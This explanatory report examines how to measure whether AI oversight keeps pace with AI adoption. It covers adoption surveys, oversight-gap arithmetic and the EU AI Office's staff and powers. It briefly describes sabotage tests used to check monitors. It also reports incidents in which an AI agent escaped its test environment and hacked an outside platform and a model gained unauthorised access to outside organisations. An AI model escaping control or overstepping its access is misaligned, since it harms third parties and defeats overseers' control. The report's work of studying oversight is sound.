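# Is oversight of AI keeping pace with its use? How to measure the gap

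## What it means for oversight to fall behind use

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking what AI systems do and correcting them, or the people who run them, when something goes wrong. Government regulators, independent auditors, organisations that collect reports of AI failures, and the firms that build or use the systems share this work. Generative AI has spread through workplaces and institutions faster than personal computers or the commercial internet did, according to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), and much of the system for overseeing it is still being developed. Many people worry that oversight has fallen behind, but the gap is hard to measure, partly because they do not all mean the same thing by it.

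### Research, deployment and oversight move at different speeds

The gap between oversight and use depends on how widely AI systems are deployed, meaning put to real use by a firm, a public body or the public. A model that breaks records in a laboratory but has no users needs checking only there, whereas a five-year-old scoring program that a thousand banks rely on needs checking at each bank. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. That mismatch is real, but it does not yet show that oversight is behind, because it concerns the speed of research rather than deployment.

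Research can be well ahead of deployment. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which covers robots and other machines that run on general AI models, presents its argument as forward-looking because direct evidence of such machines in use is still limited.

Research speed still matters indirectly, because new abilities change how much checking each use needs and can make rules outdated. For example, some current rules set developers' duties based on thresholds for the computing power used to train a model. Developers can now also improve a model by using more computing power while it answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may weaken such thresholds.

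The usual measure of deployment is the adoption rate, the share of people or organisations that use AI. The rate means little without a stated definition of use, because a firm where one employee once asked a chatbot a question and a firm that uses AI to screen every job applicant can both count as users.

### Demand, capacity, achievement and gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful vocabulary, though it addresses the narrower problem of how to tell whether people can still supervise AI research inside the leading companies as AI takes over more of that research. It defines oversight as the extent to which an actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors. A manager who approves work she cannot follow has some control over it but lacks the understanding that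 oversight also requires.

Their terms carry over to AI use at large with small changes:

- Oversight demand is the amount of checking that the AI in use calls for, given its risks.
- Oversight capacity is the checking that institutions could do with their present powers, people, money, skills and access to information.
- Oversight achieved is the checking they actually do, which can fall short of capacity.
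- The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

The second definition needs to include powers and access to information because nobody has the control over an economy, or the access to its records, that management has within a company. A company's management runs both the work and the checks on it, and can open any file. An outside inspector with time and expertise but no right to demand records has very little capacity for oversight.

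Most of the forces that Chan and colleagues describe also apply outside the laboratory. AI works faster than people, so it produces more to review per hour. People who stop doing a job by hand lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors in it, and an employer may cut the staff who could have done the checking. A benefits office that automates its casework faces all of these problems. Other forces narrow the gap. AI systems leave extensive logs, employers can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept, and AI tools can do some of the checking. Better systems may also make fewer errors than people, which would lower the demand for oversight.

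The measurements are harder to apply to a whole economy than to a single company, because no outsider can carry them out at that scale. A company can sample its AI-generated output and count the defects at each level of human review, which Chan and colleagues regard as a direct measure of the gap. It can also order an AI system to sabotage experiments in a test environment and record the share of attempts that its monitors catch. This staged test measures only the capacity for oversight, not what staff do on an ordinary working day.

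Demand for oversight is the hardest of the quantities to determine. Oversight costs money and slows work, so people who weigh these drawbacks differently will disagree about how much is enough. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking changes in demand rather than its absolute level. The same approach works for AI in use, but it can show that a gap is growing without showing how large it was at the start.

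### How capacity can grow while the gap widens

Suppose a hypothetical country has one inspectorate for AI hiring tools, and a proper check of one tool takes 20 hours a year. Employers use 500 tools in year 1 and 1,000 in year 3. Over the same period, the legislature raises the inspectorate's staff hours to two and a half times their year 1 level.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight demand (hours) | 10,000 | 20,000 |
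| Oversight capacity (hours) | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Oversight achieved (hours) | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Oversight gap (hours) | 7,000 | 12,000 |
| Share of demand met | 30% | 40% |

Capacity grew by 150% and demand by only 100%, yet the gap widened from 7,000 hours to 12,000 because oversight started from a low base. Demand rose by 10,000 hours, so the inspectorate would have had to add 10,000 hours of checking to keep the gap constant, more than quadrupling its work from 3,000 hours. If demand and achieved oversight both kept growing at the rates in the table, the gap would keep widening until about year 7 and close soon after year 9.

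So the table shows oversight catching up when measured by growth rates alone, but falling behind when measured by unchecked hours alone. The share of demand met is the better guide to where oversight is heading, and the hours are the better guide to how much goes unchecked now.

The gap also has two parts. In year 3 the inspectorate lacked the staff to supply 10,000 of the missing hours, but it could have supplied the other 2,000 and did not. Chan and colleagues name financial cost and negligence among the reasons organisations forgo oversight they could carry out.

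### Who does the checking, and what they can see

Some of the terms used here come from European Union law. A provider supplies an AI system and a deployer uses it in its work, so a bank that buys a credit-scoring program is a deployer. A high-risk system is an AI system used for a purpose that EU law treats as risky, such as hiring or credit scoring. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and developers can build it into many products. A small number of these models underlie applications in many sectors and countries, so a regulator responsible for one sector can easily see a product without noticing the model it is built on.

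Public regulators have the legal power to demand documents, inspect premises and impose penalties. What they examine depends on their mandate, their staff numbers and the complaints they receive. An applicant who never learns that a program rejected her will not complain, so the regulator will probably not hear of the case. AEI's *The Value of Waiting* reports more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level. These documents may add to capacity, but they are not inspections, so their number indicates little about how much checking takes place.

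An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system or its operator against stated criteria, ending in a finding. Auditors can examine a single system in depth, but only within the access and criteria they have, and an update a month later may make their findings out of date. *The Moral Check* (2026) rates the evidence behind impact assessments, standardised model documentation and similar instruments as high on process and weak on outcomes. The available metrics track things like whether paperwork is complete and audits are filed on time, and they have not been linked to any measured reduction in harm.

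Incident reporting instead starts with harm. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system led to harm, and some databases also count near misses. A database includes only events that somebody noticed, connected to AI and reported. If reports rise tenfold, harm may have risen tenfold, or a new law may have required hospitals to report. We can't tell which from the database alone, and it doesn't include the number of uses that went well.

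The most direct oversight of an AI system comes from the controls of the firm that deploys it. The firm can measure how often its staff override the system, how long they take to respond to a fault and how often they roll back an update. Outsiders seldom get those numbers, and a firm has little reason to publish bad ones. *The Moral Check* finds strong evidence for such controls in software that serves as a medical device and weak evidence in frontier AI, the most advanced general models.

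These kinds of checking overlap, so adding them together would count some work twice. They can also all miss the same use of AI. If an employee pastes customer records into a chatbot on her own phone, her employer's controls, the auditor and the regulator may all fail to detect it, and it will enter an incident database only if the records leak and someone traces the leak back to what she did.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

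The fear that society controls technology too late is much older than today's AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, stated it in its best-known form in 1980. He argued that people can still steer a technology early in its life, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

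*Social Control of Technological Risks* treats the Collingridge dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control. As a technology spreads, people learn more about it, but it becomes harder to control because it gains owners, workers and customers with an interest in keeping it as it is. Control requires technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. The first three are fairly close to the components of oversight capacity, and the need for the fourth helps explain why that capacity can go unused.

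Experience since the 1970s refutes a literal reading of the dilemma, under which control would be impossible. Regulation of environmental and safety risks has often lagged behind the technology and then caught up, as it did with car exhausts. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that a late start is tolerable only where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. It also finds that societies manage risks better when they already know how the harm comes about, even if the technology is new. They struggle with capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, which describes general-purpose AI models well. A biased hiring tool is an easier case because discrimination by employers was familiar long before they used software.

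Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, including keeping several technical options open and limiting how entrenched any one technology becomes. For a deployer of AI today, that might mean a contract it can leave within a month. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

The pacing problem, an idea that the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Lyria Bennett Moses helped to develop, concerns speed. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines it as the "structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change". It often appears alongside Collingridge's difficulty, but either problem can exist without the other. Parliaments that could legislate overnight would still not know what to forbid, and laws would still lag behind technology even if everyone knew the harms in advance.

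Some delay is ordinary. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, reserves the term "pacing problem" for a lag that is "inordinate and unreasonable", but this leaves open how long is too long. Deciding that requires a measure of time as well as a measure of amount. Oversight lag is the number of years between a technology's mass launch and the first working oversight of it. A statute with no inspectors to enforce it does not end the lag. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* divides delay into observational, institutional and distributive lags. It proposes tracking them by how long reporting, institutional response and distributional adjustment each take, along with indicators of coverage.

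### Is speed really to blame?

Many critics attribute gaps in oversight to a shortage of political will or money rather than to the speed of technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *Tech policy is only frustrating 90% of the time*, argue that policy does not have to move as fast as technology because it addresses technology's effects on people. The US Federal Trade Commission has used its existing authority against AI companies that made deceptive claims, and long-established law forbids discrimination whether or not a machine is involved. They attribute slow policy to partisan gridlock and a system of government biased towards inaction, neither of which is specific to technology.

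Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm, in The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* (2023), go further and deny that AI got ahead of governments. Governments paid for AI research, offered tax breaks and wrote strategies to speed adoption. In 2023, for example, the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI institutes. On this account, oversight is missing because of what governments chose to promote.

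Others defend delay as good policy. AEI compares a regulator to a business that puts off an investment until a fast-changing market becomes clearer, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a hasty legal response is more dangerous than the technology. A gap in the law may also be partly invented. Leenes (2026) warns in *Regulating the new* that interested parties sometimes misdescribe the facts to make existing law look inapplicable. By contrast, Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* that general legal principles can't handle AI's opacity, autonomy and systemic risks, which need their own rules.

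Comparisons between countries and within a single government could separate these explanations. The same AI products reach many countries within months of each other, so if regulators in similar countries do very different amounts of checking, the speed of the technology cannot account for the difference. Within one government, if an inspectorate is as far behind on checking scaffolding as on checking hiring software, its problem predates AI.

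The order of events within a single case is even more informative. If officials know of a harm and have the power to act but leave posts unfilled, they lack will or money. If they have staff and funds but their rules are out of date before they take effect, speed is the better explanation. If they are waiting deliberately, there should be evidence of it, such as a review date and a programme to collect data in the meantime. In the invented inspectorate, the 2,000 unused hours suggest a problem of management or will. The 10,000 hours it never had are ambiguous, because the legislature may have refused the money or failed to foresee the demand.

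Both explanations are probably right, but for different kinds of rules. Rapid technical change most affects rules that describe the technology itself, such as thresholds for training compute. Rules against a harm become outdated more slowly, and when they go unenforced, the cause is more likely a lack of money or will.

### The order of the steps

Measurement starts with use, because the need for oversight depends on who uses AI and for what. The next step is to count regulators, auditors, incident reports and controls inside firms, each in its own units. The growth rates of use and oversight can then be compared, along with their starting levels, which matter for the reason shown in the hiring-tool example. National totals can hide weak spots, so the next step is to look for sectors and uses where risk is high and there is little checking. Comparing AI with earlier technologies then helps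 show whether its oversight lag is unusual. Choosing a remedy comes last, because hiring more inspectors will not help much where the existing ones are not carrying out inspections.

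## Measuring how fast AI use is spreading

At the end of 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, 41% of US workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% worked for an employer that used AI in some form. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), takes these figures from three surveys. A news story could report any of them as the AI adoption rate.

The right measure of AI use depends on the kind of oversight. An inspectorate that visits firms needs to know how many firms use AI, while a consumer protection agency needs to know how many people do. Hours of use are better for estimating how much AI-assisted work needs checking, because a count of users doesn't show how much each one uses AI.

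The share of employees who count as AI users depends on how often they must use it to qualify. According to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026), Gallup polled 23,717 US employees in February 2026 and found that 50% used AI at work at least occasionally, 28% used it daily or a few times a week, and 13% used it daily.

All of these measures leave out people who are affected by someone else's use of AI. When a recruiter uses an AI program to rank CVs, the surveys count the recruiter as a user but not the job applicants, though the applicants may need oversight more than the recruiter does. Adoption is therefore only a rough proxy for the demand for oversight.

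### What people report

The most detailed series on individuals' use of AI comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming added questions on generative AI to it, as they describe in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). They define the term, name a few products such as ChatGPT, then ask "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and whether people use it outside work. They copied the wording from questions about computers in an official 1984 US survey to compare the two technologies.

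People who join online panels may be keener on technology than other people. To check for this, Bick and colleagues asked a second online panel the same questions, and 40.7% used generative AI, compared with 39.6% in their own panel. They also compared their results with a Pew survey that recruited people by postal address, including some without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults had used ChatGPT in February 2024, and Bick and colleagues found 29% later that year. Their panel does not seem to inflate the figures much.

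The share of adults who use generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). The FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed adults who had used it for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, and the share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%.

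When the tracker in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) was updated on 18 November, the survey's May 2026 wave was still the newest it included. The tracker also includes a survey by Hartley and colleagues in which use at work has recently fallen, while Gallup and Bick and colleagues both report continued growth. All these figures are self-reported, so they probably miss AI that people do not notice, such as features inside other software.

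Mixing original and revised estimates can distort growth rates. Bick and colleagues first put adoption in late 2024 at 39.6%, but the published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives 45% for the same period. Measuring growth from the old figure to the 2026 figure gives an annual rate of around 30%, compared with 20% in the revised series.

### Why surveys of firms range from 18% to 78%

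The 18% comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks on a rotating sample of 1.2 million businesses. The survey received about 20,000 responses per round at the end of 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and about 14% in retail. TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

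The 78% figure comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, for which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed 1,032 executives in November 2025. The figure is the share of workers whose firms use AI, so a firm with 10,000 employees counts a thousand times as much as a firm with ten. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only about 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56%. Large firms use AI more, so weighting by employment raises the result. Allen thinks these differences in samples and units are the most likely main reason the estimates vary.

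But weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, applies employment weights to the Census survey, which raises the adoption rate from 18% to 32%, less than a quarter of the way to the Atlanta Fed's 78%. When the Atlanta Fed counts every firm in its sample equally, its figure falls only to 69%.

Differences between the survey questions probably explain much of the rest. The Atlanta Fed lists seven technologies, including robotics and data processing with machine learning, and counts a firm as an AI user if it uses any of them. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the past two weeks, and Allen suggests that respondents may count only substantial use. He also suggests that senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. He recommends using the Census figure for the share of businesses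 that use AI, the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who do, and the Atlanta figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI at work.

The Census series also has a break, because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", which excluded simple tasks such as drafting emails. It now asks about use in any business function. Under the old wording, adoption grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025, which implies a level of about 9.6%. By the end of the year, adoption was 18% under the new wording. Most of that jump came from the change in wording, so joining the two series would make AI use appear to nearly double in three months. The jump also varied by industry, from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing, so no single correction factor would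 work for every industry.

Even a consistent count of firms that use AI gives little information about how much they do with it. In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. The paper also reports that workers use AI for their tasks in some firms that have not formally adopted it, and that some firms have formally adopted AI but their workers do not use it.

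### Europe, and two figures from Stanford

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, tracks AI use among enterprises with ten or more employees. The share using AI was 7.7% in 2021, 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). The share grew by an average of 27% a year from 2021 to 2025, but almost all of the increase came in the last two years, when it grew 57% a year.

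The European 20% and the American 18% are not comparable, because Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than five employees, which make up about 57% of US firms. Adoption also varies widely within the EU. The Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports rates of 42.0% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania, so an inspectorate in Copenhagen faces a far larger share of AI-using firms than one in Bucharest under the same EU law. Sectors differ too, with EU adoption above 60% in information and communication, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*.

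Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contains two easily misread US adoption rates, one almost double the other. The higher one appears in the statement that generative AI reached 53% "population-level adoption" within three years. That figure is for US adults aged 18 to 64, although the phrase suggests the world's population. It comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, whose four quarterly results for 2025 average 52.6%. The same chapter reports a US adoption rate of 28.3% for the second half of 2025, as measured by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute.

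The other number, 88%, is the share of respondents to a McKinsey survey who said their organisation used AI in at least one function, up from 78% a year earlier. Stanford HAI calls such results "directional rather than comprehensive". Its chapter summary gives 70% for organisations using generative AI, while the chart in the chapter gives 79%. The 88% should not be used to estimate how many organisations there are to oversee, especially since the Census Bureau's much larger sample gives about 20% for US firms.

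### A worked example: users against hours

Series that cover different periods can be compared by their annual growth rates. The annual rate is (latest value / first value)^(4/n) − 1, where n is the number of quarters between the two values. For adults who use generative AI, the value rose from 44.6 to 61.8 in seven quarters, so the annual growth rate is (61.8/44.6)^(4/7) − 1, or 20%.

For hours, the same method gives annual growth of 33%, based on a rise from 4.1% to 6.3% over six quarters. ALFRED's *Real-Time Population Survey*, a catalogue of the data, shows that the hours series began in the fourth quarter of 2024, one quarter later than the series on users. Counting seven quarters would wrongly give 28%.

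Even 33% may be too low. The FRED Blog's starting value for the share of work hours that AI saves is 1.6%, which *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives for the first quarter of 2025. If the 4.1% is also from that quarter, hours grew by 41% a year.

| Share of US adults, workers or work hours | Start | Second quarter of 2026 | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
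| Adults using generative AI, from Q3 2024 | 44.6% | 61.8% | 20% |
| Adults using generative AI, from Q4 2024 | 46.3% | 61.8% | 21% |
| Workers using it for their job, from Q3 2024 | 33.3% | 45.2% | 19% |
| Workers using it for their job, from Q4 2024 | 31.0% | 45.2% | 29% |
| Work hours assisted, from Q4 2024 | 4.1% | 6.3% | 33% |

The choice of starting quarter can greatly change the measured growth rate of AI use at work. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), adoption dipped by two percentage points at the end of 2024, perhaps only because of sampling error. Starting from that dip raises the growth rate from 19% to 29%.

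These numbers also help explain why hours of AI use grew faster than the number of users. Dividing the share of work hours spent using AI by the share of workers who use it gives a rough average of 13% of each user's working time in late 2024 and 14% in mid-2026. Because this average rose only slightly, most of the extra hours came from new users. The numbers only weakly support FRED Blog's reading that existing users are relying on AI more.

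The hours are estimated from broad answers. A worker might report that she works 40 hours over five days, uses AI on several days but not all, and spends between 15 minutes and an hour on it each time. She could have used it for 15 minutes on two days, about 1% of her week, or for an hour on four days, which is 10%. Adding up such ranges narrows the published paper's estimate only to between 1% and 7% of work hours assisted by AI in late 2024. The trend in these estimates is more reliable than their level, provided that people keep answering in the same way.

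I would not compare oversight with growth in the number of users alone, because that growth has to slow down. At 20% a year, every adult in the survey would be a user in under three years. The growth rate would then be zero even if each person's use were still rising, whereas hours of use have much more room to grow.

### Capacity to run agents is not use

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, may increase the need for oversight more than chatbots do, but good counts of their use are scarce. In nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey reported using agents at scale. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

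Epoch AI derives the 4.6 from chip sales and from how well each chip runs agents. It therefore rises when a better chip is sold, even if nobody runs agents on it, so it doesn't measure growth in use. AI companies also use much of the capacity themselves. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month, and none of that is deployment to the public. The number of tasks completed with a given amount of computing power also varies, because an agent can use far more of it on one hard problem than on a hundred easy ones.

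Computing capacity limits how much AI can be used. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that, on current trends, demand for the long tasks typical of agents will soon strain supply and raise prices. If so, the growth of capacity would limit the growth of use. The 4.6 figure is best kept as a warning of how quickly agent use could grow, alongside the 33% figure for hours that people report.

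### Did generative AI spread faster than the PC and the internet?

Bick and colleagues measure adoption of each technology from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. They based these dates partly on ChatGPT's answers. Three years after launch, 20% of US adults used a PC, compared with 56% for generative AI. The internet took about seven years to reach 60%, and generative AI passed that level in three and a half years.

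Other launch dates do not overturn the result. Three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then makes PC adoption look even slower. The internet would match generative AI's pace only if generative AI's launch were moved back to about 2019, when it had no mass-market product.

The more serious objection is that generative AI arrived on devices people already had. A PC was expensive in 1981, and going online in 1995 took a modem and a contract with an internet provider. By 2022, about 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access, and ChatGPT was free. The early figures fit this explanation. In 2024, 34% of adults used generative AI outside work, compared with 5% for PCs in 1984. The rates at work were almost equal, at 27% for generative AI and 25% for PCs. But by late 2025, generative AI's third year, 41% of workers used it, so it was ahead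 at work too.

The claim is therefore true of the number of users, but it is weak evidence that AI has changed work faster than the PC did. The 1984 survey did not record how long people spent at their computers. The low cost of AI also matters for oversight. In 1984, somebody had to approve the purchase of a computer before anyone in an office could use it, whereas an employee can now start using a chatbot without asking anyone.

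### Do consequential uses spread slowly?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that headline adoption figures are a poor guide to the uses that matter most. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from diffusion, the process by which people and organisations change how they work. They say diffusion is slow because staff have to learn, firms have to reorganise, and fields where errors can kill require long testing. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they first had to redesign their layouts and workflows. If the argument holds for AI, overseers have more time than the adoption figures suggest, particularly in fields where mistakes would do the most harm.

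Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) uses a survey in which Bick and colleagues asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their main tasks AI regularly helps with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks have an adoption rate above 50%. Use is well below predictions where records are sensitive or mistakes have serious consequences: 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, compared with a predicted 61%. Use is also well below predictions for prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance.

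Firms do not expect AI use to spread quickly either. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, only 4% of firms, on net, expect to start using AI over the next three years. US firms' recent forecasts over shorter periods have been accurate. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and TechInformed reports that just over 21% were. Their three-year forecasts have no track record yet.

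Other figures from 2026 suggest faster diffusion. Bick and colleagues found that in the year to the second quarter of 2026, AI use at work rose from 49.6% to 71.9% among managers and from 52.4% to 69.5% in professional, scientific and technical services. Both series jumped by ten points or more in a single quarter of 2025, which suggests noise in these smaller samples, but managers' use rose by another ten points after that jump. In mathematics, Epoch AI found that the share of preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August 2026, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of that rise may be because mathematicians have become more likely to disclose AI use, but four months is a very short time for a profession to change how it works.

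The slow-diffusion argument has held up best where an institution must approve a system before anyone can use it, as in medicine. It has held up less well where professionals can start using AI without approval and judge the output themselves. This use can also be high-stakes. A manager who asks a chatbot to compare two job candidates has brought AI into a hiring decision, even if her firm has never bought a hiring tool.

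## Counting what governments can supervise

Since a count of AI laws is a poor measure of oversight capacity, it is better to ask six questions about the regulator:

- Mandate: does a law make this body responsible for the work?
- Powers: can it demand documents, test systems and punish violations now, or only from some later date?
- Staff: how many people with the right skills are in post and doing this work?
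- Budget: how much money has the legislature approved for it?
- Information: can it see a company's systems and records if the company objects?
- Actions: what has it requested, tested, ordered or fined?

The first five questions concern the capacity for oversight, and the last concerns how much oversight actually takes place. Averaging the answers would be a mistake, because a large staff cannot make up for a lack of access.

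The table applies the questions to a law that has no enforcer yet and to three public bodies. The European Commission's AI Office enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI models. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until recently as CAISI, tests AI models for the US government. The AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work in the UK.

| | Law with no enforcer | EU AI Office | US CAISSI | UK AISI |
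|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate in law | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Powers over companies | No | Since August 2026 | No | No |
| Staff | None | 145, about half of them on the AI Act | Under a third of AISI's | About 250 in 2025 |
| Budget | None | €46.5m, as reported in 2025 | $10m a year, plus a loan | Roughly $80m to $90m a year |
| Information | None | Can compel it | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Actions | None | Information requests | Tests, with results unpublished since June 2026 | Tests that find flaws developers acknowledge |

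### How many people work at the AI Office?

Published staff figures for the AI Office range from about 30 to 145, mainly because they cover different groups of people.

| Date | Number | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole office |
| December 2024 | About 30 | Staff implementing the AI Act |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole office |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | Whole office |
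| Mid-2026 | More than 40 | Safety unit |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | Unit that evaluates models |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | Whole office |
| 30 July 2026 | 38 | Safety team |
| 30 July 2026 | 34 | Regulation and compliance team |
| July 2026 | 38 | Extra posts, proposed only |

The 2024 figures come from *Getting serious about AI rules* by Voss (2024), a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The mid-2026 figures come from a reply to Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* by Pisonero Hernández. A Commission official gave Soares the breakdown by team, which appears in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

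The widely repeated figure of 36 staff comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It almost certainly describes the same safety unit that other sources put at 38 or just over 40. The small differences could come from vacancies or the date of the count. The figure leaves out the regulation and compliance team, which also works on the Act. Together the two teams have 72 people, which is probably the best figure for the office's enforcement staff. The office's total of 145 is too high for that purpose because the office also promotes AI innovation and handles international coordination.

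The number 38 appears twice in the table by coincidence. McNeil (2026) reported on 31 July, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, that the EU was adding 38 people to the office who would begin monitoring AI companies. But Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. They add no capacity until the budget passes and the office fills them.

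From December 2024 to July 2026, the whole office grew by 71%, or about 40% a year. The staff working on the Act grew faster, from about 30 to 72, if Voss's figure of 30 covered the same kinds of work. Voss wanted more than 200 people in the two teams by the end of 2025.

Pay explains only part of the shortfall. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that in 2025 the office advertised salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn more than a million dollars. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while waiting. The office can hire only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance nationalities. AISI pays more than ordinary civil service rates and accepts almost any nationality for many technical roles. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

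Some of the gaps have since closed. The post of lead scientific adviser was still empty in autumn 2025, although applications had closed in December 2024. By August 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, but they can't replace full-time staff.

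### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them. It gained that power on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three steps of increasing severity:

1. The office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other information.
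2. If these are insufficient, or the expert panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code.
3. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The Commission imposes these fines itself, which avoids a weakness of EU data protection law, where 27 national authorities enforce the same rules with unequal resources.

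The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have their documentation ready and asked additional questions of providers whose models pose systemic risks.

In October, Virkkunen said that the EU AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office had judged them insufficient.

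More staff would not settle whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree on the answer. If the Act does not cover such models, the office lacks a mandate for one of the most serious kinds of failure it has been asked about.

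Information requests are the mildest of the three formal powers, but four months is too short to conclude that the office is timid. Christoph compares its record with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's first duties for large platforms taking effect, and none of the early proceedings led to a fine in the first year.

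Public actions also understate what the office does. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes private technical discussions with providers as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where discussions are not enough. These discussions may well improve safety, but outsiders cannot count them or see what they changed.

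The office does have the advantage of supervising few companies. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the code of practice that providers can use to show compliance. A staff of 72 would mean 2.7 people per signatory. The true ratio is lower, since some providers have not signed and the staff have other duties, but it is high enough for detailed supervision of the largest developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

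### Is Europe's AI law a cautionary tale?

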